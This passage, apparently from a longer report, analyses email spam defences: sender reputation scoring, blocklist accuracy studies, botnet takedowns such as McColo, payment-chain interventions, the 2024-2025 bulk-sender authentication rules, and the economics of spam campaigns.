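In Metro's example, Gmail would treat mail from a domain scoring below 5 as spam, accept mail from a domain scoring above 80, and send the rest to a statistical filter that examined the message. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor's paper, which reports that spammy domains clustered around zero and good ones between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2, enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

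Taylor was confident that the low scores were right because users who disagreed could have marked the messages as legitimate, which would have raised the scores. That reasoning holds only if users look in their spam folders. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen concede in *The War Against Spam*, a later account of Google's system, that many users hardly ever do. A low score can therefore persist partly because it sends mail to a folder that the users who might correct it rarely open.

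Google did not publish its scores. Taylor and his colleagues avoided even sorting a user's spam folder by how suspicious each message was, because spammers regularly test whether their mail gets through and would have learned from the order. Because the scores were secret, smaller receivers could not use them either. Justin Mason, a developer of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, commented under Buchheit's post that the old DNS blocklists were still the only reputation data available to the public. By 2009 most large providers used reputation systems, according to *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009), an industry group's press release published by Dark Reading.

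### An old domain and one registered yesterday

The simple formula breaks down for a domain with no history, since it divides zero by zero. It is not much better after ten good messages, when it gives a perfect score on almost no evidence. A common statistical remedy is to give every new domain an imaginary starting record. Suppose a provider has found that 80 per cent of mail from new domains is spam. It could start each domain with 20 legitimate messages and 80 spam messages:

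```
score = 100 × (legitimate messages + 20) / (all messages + 100)
```

The numbers here are invented, and Google's actual method may differ.

| Domain | Legitimate messages | Spam messages | Simple score | Score with starting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain, few complaints | 99,800 | 200 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Registered yesterday, no mail yet | 0 | 0 | None | 20.0 |
| New domain after 10 good messages | 10 | 0 | 100 | 27.3 |
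| New domain after 300 good messages | 300 | 0 | 100 | 80.0 |
| New domain after 300 spam messages | 0 | 300 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Old domain after a hijacker sends 10,000 spam messages | 99,800 | 10,200 | 90.7 | 90.7 |

The starting record hardly affects the old domain but determines how the provider treats the new one. An honest newcomer needs 300 good messages to reach Metro's upper threshold. A spammer can send 300 bad ones before the score falls to the lower threshold, then abandon the domain and start again at 20 with another. Until then, the content filter still checks his messages.

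The last row shows a different weakness, because a criminal who takes over the old domain could send more than 24,000 spam messages before its score fell below 80. A provider can limit this by giving more weight to recent behaviour, and Taylor and colleagues say that Google's reputations could change very quickly in some circumstances. But an honest sender can then lose a reputation that took years to earn because of one bad day.

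The counts of good and bad messages come from content filters and from users. Taylor and colleagues describe how Google's software classified each message automatically and users corrected it with the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The sender's score then helped to classify its next message, and the result updated the score. The open-source mail server Stalwart similarly keeps the past spam scores of each sender's IP address, network, domain and email address, and uses them to adjust the score of a new message. Users supply evidence that the software lacks, but not very reliably. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a system that treats silence as approval will count most of it as legitimate. Waiting for more reports gives the spammer more time, so the filtering company Cloudmark tries to reach a verdict from the first few.

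### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Spammers can abandon a name with a bad reputation because a new one costs so little. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled the consequences mathematically in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round of their model, the members of a large online community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. The table shows what a member earns.

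| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Member cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Member cheats | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see each name's history. If members cannot change names, the community can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. If members can change names freely, this punishment fails, because a cheater can earn a payoff of 2, drop the name and return looking like a newcomer.

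The community could instead threaten that everyone will cheat forever after a single offence. This would work among members who never made mistakes, but in a large community somebody soon cheats by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation collapses. The more robust solution is to require newcomers to cooperate even though established members sometimes cheat them. A cheat who returns under a new name has to go through this again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

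Honest newcomers pay the same dues because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick calculate the cost. If a share α of members leaves each round and new members replace them, then in a large community with very few mistakes:

```
average earnings per round = 1 − α / (2 − α)
```

Members would each earn 1 if everyone cooperated. With 10 per cent turnover, they earn about 0.95, and established members need to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. With 20 per cent turnover, earnings fall to about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do significantly better while members can take new names for free. A more careful scoring formula therefore cannot remove the distrust of newcomers that free names create.

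Email differs from the model because a spammer may make his profit on the first day and have no interest in a long membership, so the threat of future dues would not deter him. Receivers have to apply their distrust to his first messages, which they can do because they control delivery.

The model also explains a shift in how some receivers use reputation. In June 2024 the Japanese internet provider IIJ (2024) reported a rise in spam from throwaway domains with correct SPF and DKIM records. It found blocklists of such domains "not all that effective" and suggested that a list of trusted domains, combined with filters, may work better. Senders must then earn a good record, which is how Friedman and Resnick's dues work. A receiver that took this approach to the extreme would accept mail only from people it already knew. Levine (2024), in *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email*, objects that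 this replaces the spam problem with an "introduction problem" that is, if anything, harder.

Spammers can also exploit another domain's good reputation. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used software to open thousands of accounts at free email services, whose domains had good reputations and whose mail passed SPF and DKIM. The services required each new user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The spammers passed the puzzles to people, some of them paid and others unaware of what they were helping with. The email services then had to keep their own records on each account, and again faced the problem that spammers could easily get new names.

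Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid the dues. One is to charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out honest members who are poor. Email had a similar dispute in 2007, when five large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. Buchheit, who created Gmail, argued that a good reputation system could provide reliable delivery without punishing non-profits, mailing lists and start-ups that could not afford to pay. But he was writing about established high-volume senders, and a new start-up has no reputation yet.

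The other solution is to let each person obtain only one pseudonym per community, which an intermediary certifies after checking their real identity. A cryptographic technique, the blind signature, lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so it cannot later link the pseudonym to the person. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without exposing anyone's identity. Members must still trust the intermediary to issue only one pseudonym per person, and a cheat could use other people's identities to get more. The domain name system has no such limit, so one person can register as many domains as they can afford.

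### How a new sender earns trust

In email, the main burden on a new sender is delay. Companies that start sending from a new domain or IP address increase their volume gradually, which the trade calls warming up. Word to the Wise, an email delivery consultancy, explains that internet providers limit how fast a doubtful sender can deliver mail while they work out whether it is genuine. Some put the sender's messages in both the inbox and the bulk folder, then watch whether recipients retrieve the bulk mail and mark it "not spam".

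A new sender that starts slowly gives the provider time to see how recipients respond. If a company sent 100,000 messages in its first hour, the provider would have to decide what to do with nearly all of them before many recipients had responded. O'Reilly's *Regarding Reputation* describes how SenderBase, an early scoring service, checked how long an address had been active and whether internet providers had received complaints about it. This helped it distinguish large, established senders from sites that appeared overnight and sent millions of messages an hour.

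A sender that starts with a bad reputation has trouble improving it. Word to the Wise's 2017 advice on Gmail points out that users are less likely to interact with mail in the bulk folder, even if they want it. Gmail uses these interactions to judge senders, so a sender whose mail lands there has fewer chances to prove itself.

Friedman and Resnick's analysis suggests that this is a relatively wasteful way to collect dues. They note that schemes in which newcomers start with low stakes and slowly build trust are less efficient than the one they model, in which established members gain much of what newcomers lose. Delaying a newsletter similarly hurts the sender without giving anyone else a matching benefit, apart from protection against spam.

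### How often blocklists are wrong

Sinha and colleagues measured the errors of four blocklists on a university network of more than 7,000 machines. For about ten days in June 2008, they checked the sources of just over a million delivered messages. That was too many to sort by hand, so they treated SpamAssassin's classifications as correct. On four hand-sorted mailboxes, SpamAssassin had wrongly flagged about 0.5 per cent of legitimate messages and missed about 5 per cent of spam.

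| Blocklist | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | Legitimate sources wrongly flagged | Spam messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |

About a fifth of the messages were legitimate. A server that refused everything on the Spamhaus list would have lost roughly 1,300 legitimate messages in ten days, and one that relied on SORBS would have lost about 20,000. SORBS had listed six Gmail servers, and listing a server affects every user whose mail passes through it. Yahoo and AOL included the user's own IP address in messages written in a web browser, but Gmail left it out. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this omission may have led SORBS to list Gmail's servers instead of individual users.

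The Spamhaus, SpamCop and SORBS blocklists together missed 21 per cent of the spam. The missed messages came from 67,442 outside machines, only 100 of which sent 20 or more to the university. Most of the machines were visible there for one second, although the paper gives the share as 90 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another. A machine that sends so little to any one network may stop sending before it has hit enough spamtraps to be listed.

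The false positive rates are less certain than they look. When the researchers slightly raised SpamAssassin's threshold for calling a message spam, the apparent rate for Spamhaus rose from 0.6 to 4.0 per cent, but some of the messages newly counted as legitimate were probably spam. SpamAssassin can also use blocklist entries in its own scoring, and if it did so here, the comparison favoured the lists. The results are also old and come from one university, and SORBS closed in 2024.

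In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) studied 47 feeds of IP addresses suspected of several kinds of attack, supplied by security companies and volunteers. Over 97 per cent of the addresses in the spam feeds appeared in only one of them. Each feed's operator may have seen a different small part of the problem, or many entries may have been wrong.

The researchers also tested how well the feeds covered scanners, machines that probe others across the internet for weaknesses. Over three months in 2018, they recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where nearly any visitor is suspect. All the scanning feeds together contained 1.7 per cent of these scanners, and only around 10 per cent of those that probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day. The typical delay before a feed listed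 a scanner was one to three days, though one feed took almost nine. These figures are weak evidence about spam but more relevant to AI agents that probe websites for weaknesses.

The feeds also contained plain mistakes. Li and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including Dropbox and GitHub. A company that automatically blocked everything on such a feed could cut its staff off from services they used every day. The researchers found similar patterns in data from 2016.

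Paid feeds have delays too. *A different cup of TI*, a 2020 study of commercial feeds, found little overlap between vendors. For the few entries that two vendors shared, the second vendor listed them a month after the first on average. In 14 interviews, customers seemed more concerned about saving their analysts' time than about poor coverage.

A blocklist that misses a third of spam can still be useful as the first of several checks. Suppose a receiver uses a list with Spamhaus's 2008 error rates and then a content filter with SpamAssassin's. If their errors were independent, the blocklist would miss 36.3 per cent of spam and the filter would miss 5 per cent of that, so about 1.8 per cent of spam would get through. The true figure would probably be higher, since a spammer who keeps changing machines may also keep changing the text. Adding the filter would also increase the share of legitimate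 messages blocked to about 1.1 per cent, nearly twice the share blocked by the blocklist alone.

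## How far did spam fall, and what brought it down?

The Russian security company Kaspersky classed 85.2 per cent of email as spam in 2009 and 44.99 per cent in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026). These percentages describe mail in transit, not mail in inboxes. The amount of spam people see has almost certainly fallen further, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell or run spam filters.

### Spam's share of email

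Kaspersky's annual averages for four years show the start and the end of the decline:

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam messages per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 4.6 |
| 2011 | 80.26% | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 0.8 |

The last column, which is calculated from the shares, fell by a factor of seven while the share of spam about halved, because even a large drop in spam barely changes its share when nearly all email is spam. By 2011, the share had fallen by only 5 of the eventual 40 percentage points, so most of the decline came after the best-known campaigns against spammers' networks, which ran from 2008 to 2011.

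Using one company's figures avoids mixing different definitions of spam, but Kaspersky's method has changed over time. Kaspersky says it analysed about 1.5 million spam messages a day in 2010, drawn from spamtraps and the mail of clients and partners. For 2011 it mentions more than a million messages a day from its traps, and for 2025 it refers only to its "telemetry". Its customers must also have changed over 16 years. The direction and rough size of the fall are credible, but the decimal places mean little.

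Other counts from the same period differ a good deal. De Maesschalck (2009), in *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail*, reported that in April 2009 the New York Times put spam's share at 94 per cent, 9 points above Kaspersky's average for the year. A share of 94 per cent means nearly 16 spam messages for each legitimate one, compared with fewer than 6 on Kaspersky's figure.

Spam's share of email can fall without people sending less spam. If the amount of spam had stayed constant since 2009 while legitimate mail grew sevenfold, the share Kaspersky reports would have fallen just as far. Shops and online services probably send more receipts, notifications and newsletters than they did then, so growth in legitimate mail may explain part of the decline.

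The few available estimates suggest that more spam is sent now than twenty years ago. The filtering company IronPort estimated that spammers sent 55 billion messages a day in June 2006. Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* gives a recent estimate of 160 billion a day, nearly half of all email. If both are roughly right, spam nearly tripled. Because the first estimate predates the peak, the comparison does not show how volume changed after 2009.

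Spam per person may still have dropped steeply, since many more people now use email. According to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, the average user without a filter would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008, or 123 a day. By 2023, Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 6 for each of its 2.5 billion users. The true fall could be much smaller than this twentyfold difference, because the two figures may cover different kinds of account and many Gmail accounts are probably idle.

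### What reaches the inbox

Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, claims that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. This is the provider's claim about its own filter, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing how many bad messages Gmail missed. If it is accurate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through, or about one for every 170 users.

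The 99.9 per cent claim is also hard to reconcile with a later one from Google. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) repeated the figure in December 2024 and added that a new language model "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". A filter that already stops 99.9 per cent of the spam in a given stream of mail can block almost no more of it. The 20 per cent must refer to something narrower, such as the messages that earlier stages left undecided, or to a larger stream.

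User complaints come closer to measuring how much spam reaches inboxes. Wen reports that Gmail users flagged 35 per cent fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, even though traffic had surged. This is still Google's own count, and it depends on how willing users are to report scams. Wen credits new security features, including the language model. But Google had also introduced strict rules for bulk senders that year, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of either change.

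Independent measurements are older and smaller, such as the 5 per cent of spam that SpamAssassin missed in the 2008 university study.

Email can become more dangerous even as spam declines. Spam's share of email fell slightly between 2009 and 2011, but the share of emails with malicious attachments rose from 0.85 to 3.8 per cent by Kaspersky's count. Kaspersky also found, however, that phishing emails became 15 times rarer in 2011. In 2025 its users encountered over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments, 15 per cent more than the year before.

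### Open relays and port 25

Spammers used open relays, mail servers that pass on messages from strangers, to hide where their mail came from and to make other people's machines deliver it. A spammer with a slow connection could send a relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would deliver it to all of them.

In 1998 Sendmail, then the most common mail server program, began to refuse open relaying by default. Blocklists of open relays put pressure on operators who kept the old settings. Operators made this change on the sending side, but much of the pressure to make it came from receivers.

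Spammers then moved to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In June 2006, IronPort attributed 80 per cent of spam to these computers and estimated that the daily total had risen by more than half in a year. Closing relays evidently did not reduce spam for long, though it may have slowed the growth. It also made spammers acquire botnets, which took more effort than finding a badly configured server.

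Internet providers responded by restricting port 25, which mail servers use to receive mail from one another. A home user's mail program does not need it, because it sends messages through the user's own mail provider, usually on port 587. An internet provider can therefore block its home customers' outgoing connections to port 25 without stopping their ordinary mail. With that block in place, a hijacked computer cannot contact Ben's server directly and has to send through a mail provider, which can limit the number of messages, filter them and identify the account.

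A receiver can get part of the same protection, but only for itself, by refusing mail from home connections on the Spamhaus Policy Block List. A block at the internet provider protects everyone. The provider bears the burden of the block, including complaints from customers who run mail servers at home, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

Worldwide spam totals cannot isolate the effect of closing open relays or blocking port 25, because operators made these changes over many years, at different times in different countries, while botnets were growing. Comparing providers that blocked port 25 early with similar providers that blocked it late would be more informative.

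Regional figures hint that local conditions affect how much spam a region sends. In 2011 Western Europe's share of the world's spam output fell by 4 percentage points, while Asia and Latin America together produced 59 per cent. Kaspersky attributes Western Europe's decline to computers with up-to-date software and licensed antivirus programs, which are harder to hijack. It attributes the growth elsewhere to good internet connections, low computer literacy and a lack of anti-spam laws. These explanations are plausible, but Kaspersky did not test them against others, such as port blocking, and it sells antivirus programs.

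### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included fake pharmacies and the people who controlled six major botnets. Complaints to the company had little effect. In November 2008 the Washington Post, which had been investigating McColo, presented its evidence to the two firms that connected the company to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both disconnected it. The hijacked computers were still online, but their controllers could no longer tell them what to send.

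The botnets controlled from McColo had been responsible for more than 75 per cent of the world's spam (Martin, 2009, *Spam levels recover*). *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) gives estimates of 50 to 75 per cent for the immediate drop in spam. Kaspersky reported that spam's share of mail stayed at around 73.7 per cent for a month. If the share had been about 85 per cent before, spam per legitimate message roughly halved, which is at the low end of the estimates Hines gives.

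*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), a rare academic study of the shutdown, examined seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After McColo was disconnected, spam fell sharply and varied less from day to day, while legitimate mail stayed fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays.

The spam that stopped after the McColo shutdown had been unusually easy to catch. For some of its customers, the provider discarded messages to addresses that did not exist. This removed 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. For another small group of customers, the number of messages that a blocklist caught also fell by more than spam as a whole. A company that relied entirely on blocklists would therefore have seen a smaller improvement than one that used content filters.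 Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) pointed out that the fall reported in global headlines did not always match what individual mailboxes received.

Spam began to rise again two weeks after the shutdown and took about four months to recover. Martin cites Google's finding that average volume in the second half of March 2009 matched the level before the shutdown. De Maesschalck reports growth of about 1.2 per cent a day in 2009, which would triple the volume in roughly 92 days and is consistent with that recovery time. Google recorded 25 per cent more spam in 2008 than in 2007, despite the low level in the last weeks of the year.

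*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) used a security company's reputation data to study where spam came from. Spam output fell in 87 per cent of the regions that had been sending it, but the number of addresses identified as spam sources kept rising. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less mail, or running existing ones below capacity to avoid attention. Other spammers were reportedly turning to peer-to-peer designs, in which hijacked machines pass instructions to one another, so no single hosting company can cut them all off.

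### Later botnet takedowns

Police and security companies closed the command centres of several botnets in 2010. Kaspersky compared spam's share of mail before and after:

| Botnet | Date | Drop in spam's share | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethic | January | Negligible | No lasting change |
| Waledac | Late February | 3.1 points | Back to normal by the end of May |
| Pushdo/Cutwail | August | 1.5 points | Further closures soon followed |
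| Bredolab | 25 October | 8–9 points | Partial recovery |

Bredolab was the largest of these botnets, with nearly 30 million infected computers according to the Dutch police. After its command centres closed, spam fell to 70.1 per cent of email on 28 October, its lowest share that year. Investigators also notified the owners of infected machines they could identify and told them how to remove the program. If machines stay infected after a takedown, another criminal can take them over.

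Kaspersky probably attributes too much of that autumn's decline to Bredolab's closure. October's average was 3.6 points lower than September's, but Bredolab closed only a week before the end of the month, and a drop of 8 or 9 points over one week would lower the monthly average by about 2 points. The rest must have had an earlier cause. The United States' share of the world's spam also fell too much for the last week to explain, from 15.5 per cent in August to 1.6 per cent in October.

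The Cutwail closures in August are one possible cause of the fall. Another is the closure around 1 October of SpamIt, a programme that paid spammers a commission on drug sales. Kaspersky estimated that commission-based mail, which it calls "partner" spam, had dropped to about 30 per cent of all spam by the end of the year, its lowest level. Some drug spammers had switched to advertising casinos and pornography in September, apparently because they expected SpamIt to close. Spammers lost their machines and their main employer within a few months, so nobody can say how much each loss contributed.

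The takedowns may have had a longer-lasting effect by making criminals cautious. Kaspersky observed in 2011 that botnet owners had begun sending smaller, better targeted mailings to avoid attention. Drug sellers, for instance, stopped advertising to Russian addresses, where few people bought from them. This lowered the number of messages, but some of the reduction came from leaving out people who would never have replied.

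### Cutting off payment

A spammer who loses a domain or a hijacked computer can replace it cheaply. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something harder to replace. They traced the whole chain from a spam message to a completed sale to find where an intervention would do the most damage.

The data covered August to October 2010. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reports 968 million web addresses from spam feeds and botnets, which led to 17 million domains. The team visited the sites automatically and identified those selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders, each with a different card number so that they could match payments to orders. The transaction records showed which bank had accepted each payment for the seller.

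Levchenko and colleagues found that sellers used "just a handful of banks" to take payment for 95 per cent of the goods advertised in this spam. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 per cent of the researchers' purchases, according to the project's page at ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley. The many thousands of domains therefore depended on very few business relationships.

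Spammers need a bank to accept card payments for them, and the bank depends on the card networks. Krebs on Security (2012), the blog of the reporter who investigated McColo, explains how a trademark owner could use this dependence. Visa and MasterCard forbid merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country.

1. An investigator buys from the site and learns which bank processed the payment.
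2. The trademark owner complains to the card network.
3. The network warns the bank that it may face fines.
4. The bank investigates, and either disputes the complaint or acts to prevent further sales.
5. If it does neither, the fines increase.

Most purchases in this later work went through 12 banks, and the card networks usually closed a merchant's account within a month of a complaint, according to the Krebs passage in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*. The investigators did not need to find the spammer, identify the hijacked computers or change any mail server.

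McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues argue in *Priceless* (2012) that spam campaigns for drugs or fake software would make no economic sense without paying customers. That is a good reason to expect closing merchant accounts to reduce this kind of spam, but account closures don't measure how much spam anyone sends or receives. A seller can apply for another account, switch payment methods or advertise through search engines instead.

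The sellers also learned to recognise investigators. McCoy (2016) describes how their payment processors tried to block test purchases while letting real customers through. The processors combined ordinary anti-fraud systems with blocklists of suspected investigators, which they shared with one another.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing merchant accounts would not stop the significant portion of spam that does not directly sell anything. It reported one early success, when DnB Nord, the parent of a Latvian bank in the study, confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer concerned.

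### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

Large mailbox providers used to take authentication into account and now require it. In 2022, Google began requiring mail to Gmail addresses to have some form of authentication. Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75 per cent.

In February 2024 Google added rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. These senders must pass both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, although its policy can be "none". The domain verified by at least one of the two checks must align with the domain in the From line. Marketing mail must let recipients unsubscribe with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* advises senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent, and never to let it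 reach 0.3 per cent.

Google may reject unauthenticated mail or put it in the spam folder. A sender above the 0.3 per cent limit loses access to help with delivery problems, and its mail becomes less likely to reach inboxes. Google introduced enforcement gradually and tightened it in November 2025. Once a domain reaches the 5,000-message threshold, Google permanently treats it as a bulk sender. But the threshold applies to each main domain separately, so a spammer can stay below it by spreading a mailing over many cheap domains.

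Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with similar authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* states that non-compliant mail goes to the junk folder first, and that Microsoft may reject it if the sender does not fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error message for rejected mail.

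Google reported that in 2024 Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion over the year, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders followed recommended practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* takes these figures from an article in Forbes. Valimail sells authentication services, and the numbers are Google's own. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, the two reductions together cut unauthenticated mail by more than 90 per cent.

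The fall in unauthenticated mail is strong evidence that senders responded to the rules. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains newly publish authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. The fall is much weaker evidence about spam. Unauthenticated mail can decrease without any change in spam when a legitimate company adds a missing signature, or when a spammer learns to sign, as the owners of the throwaway domains that IIJ noticed had done.

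A reduction of 265 billion messages a year is about 0.7 billion a day, or 5 per cent of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Gmail was already blocking daily. Even if all the missing messages had been spam, Google would still have had to deal with far more by other means. The main benefit may be that when nearly all honest senders authenticate, a receiver can treat the remaining unauthenticated mail much more harshly and attach a reputation to almost everything else. However, Valimail found that most email marketers had gone no further than the DMARC policy "none".

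### Measures at the source and at the receiver

Some of these measures reduced the number of messages that spammers could send, while others reduced the share that got through:

| Where it acts | Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Safer default settings | Software makers and server operators |
| Source | Blocking port 25, filtering outgoing mail | Internet and mailbox providers |
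| Source | Cleaning infected computers | Their owners |
| Source | Disconnecting hosts, closing botnets | Network companies and police |
| Receiver | Authentication, blocklists, content filters | Mailbox providers |
| Payment | Closing merchant accounts | Banks and card networks |

The bulk-sender rules belong on both sides of the table, because receivers enforce them but senders have to change their systems. Large mailbox providers also act on both sides. For example, protecting Gmail accounts from hijackers reduces the spam sent from Gmail. SecurityWeek reported Google's claim that it had cut the number of hijacked accounts by 99.7 per cent from a peak in 2011.

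The source-side measures all worked on resources that spammers borrowed or rented, such as a careless company's relay, a family's infected computer or a rack in a Californian data centre, and left the spammers' own programs unchanged. The owners or suppliers of these resources could intervene once they knew about the problem. How far AI agents depend on such resources therefore matters to the comparison.

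A rough calculation shows how much the two sides might have contributed to cleaner inboxes. It combines Kaspersky's shares with SpamAssassin's 5 per cent leak rate from 2008 and the 0.1 per cent that Google claims today. The last row assumes that Google's real leak rate is ten times the claimed figure.

| | Spam sent per 100 legitimate messages | Leak rate | Spam in the inbox per 100 legitimate messages |
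|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 576 | 5% | 29 |
| 2025, Google's claim | 82 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| 2025, ten times the claimed leak rate | 82 | 1% | 0.8 |

By Google's figure, better filtering cut inbox spam by a factor of 50, and the change in traffic cut it by a factor of 7. If Google's filter lets through ten times as much spam as the company claims, filtering contributed only a factor of 5, less than the change in traffic. Which contributed more therefore depends on a number that only Google can measure. The calculation also compares an open-source filter at one university with the world's largest email provider, whose incoming mail may not match Kaspersky's sample.

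The sevenfold change in traffic also reflects causes other than the source-side measures, including any growth in legitimate mail and the loss of spammers who quit because receivers' filters had made their business unprofitable. The effects of individual measures are hard to separate because the measures overlapped for most of two decades and nobody assigned them to countries or providers at random. McColo is the clearest case because so much changed within hours, but a sudden event mostly reveals short-term effects. A slow change, such as the replacement of old computers with better protected ones, could have mattered more without producing a visible step in the data.

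Most of the companies that supplied these figures sell spam filtering or compete on it, so they have a commercial incentive to overstate both how much spam is sent and how much of it they block.

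## Why did spam never reach zero?

A spam campaign can be profitable with almost no customers because each extra message costs the sender so little. Better filters can make these campaigns unprofitable. But some frauds earn so much from one success that they stay profitable even when nearly every message fails. Spammers have also found ways to send mail that passes the checks.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

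In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, to measure how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's controllers sent orders to most of their hijacked computers through other hijacked computers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as relays, and changed the web links in the orders that passed through. The spam still went out, but its links led to copies of the spammers' websites. The copy of the pharmacy site collected no payment details and showed an error when a visitor clicked "Checkout". The researchers counted each such visitor as a sale, although some might have changed their minds or had their cards declined.

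They followed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

All but one of the 28 buyers wanted "male-enhancement" products. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or just under $98 each.

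Blocklists did not stop the campaign. One well-known list included 81 per cent of the hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. But not every mail server used such a list, and many small domains seemed to have no effective defences.

The researchers also had Storm send the spam to test accounts. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail, while a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through 131 in 100,000. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, an implausibly high share of the messages in inboxes, more than four in ten, would have had to lead to a visit to account for the traffic. Most of the visitors probably used mail services with weaker filters or followed links from their spam folders. Spammers could therefore still find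 customers after the largest providers had kept nearly all spam out of inboxes.

### Which campaigns stop paying

The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam brought in $7.86 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammers split this about evenly with the pharmacy's operators, which left the spammers $3.93. At the time, hiring a botnet to send spam cost just under $80 per million messages, about twenty times as much.

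Storm kept sending the spam anyway. The researchers suggested that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves, so their main cost was the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, which meant the whole campaign would have earned about $3.5 million a year. The owners' half would have been $1.75 million.

The table compares Storm's spam with business email compromise in a hypothetical case where better filters let only a tenth as many messages reach readers. Losses from business email compromise average $123,000 per complaint, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The yearly cost of the botnet, the $5 cost of each targeted message and the initial success rate of one in 1,000 are invented.

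| Campaign | Cost | Revenue before | Profit before | Revenue after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam from a rented botnet, per million messages | $80 | $3.93 | −$76 | $0.39 | −$80 |
| Pharmacy spam from the spammer's own botnet, per year | $300,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,450,000 | $175,000 | −$125,000 |
| Targeted payment fraud, per 1,000 messages | $5,000 | $123,000 | $118,000 | $12,300 | $7,300 |

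The rented campaign was never profitable. The botnet owner's campaign becomes unprofitable unless he can send ten times as many messages from the same machines. Spammers did respond to filters by sending more, and Kanich and colleagues list the growth in volume among the side effects of filtering. The targeted fraud stays profitable even though nine in ten of the attempts that used to succeed now fail. A criminal would not keep the whole $123,000, but if he did, he would break even at this cost with only one success in about 24,600 messages.

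Filters can also shrink the botnet. Storm spread through spam that tricked people into installing its software, and the researchers estimated that it recruited 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day this way. If filters let through a tenth as many messages, it would recruit 350 to 850 a day, which might be too few to replace the computers that owners cleaned or threw away.

Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against applying their rates to other campaigns. The number of sales, 28, is also small enough that chance alone could have made it 20 or 40, though the rented botnet would be unprofitable at either figure.

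### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost others about $100 for each dollar of revenue it produced. The working-paper version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) puts this ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

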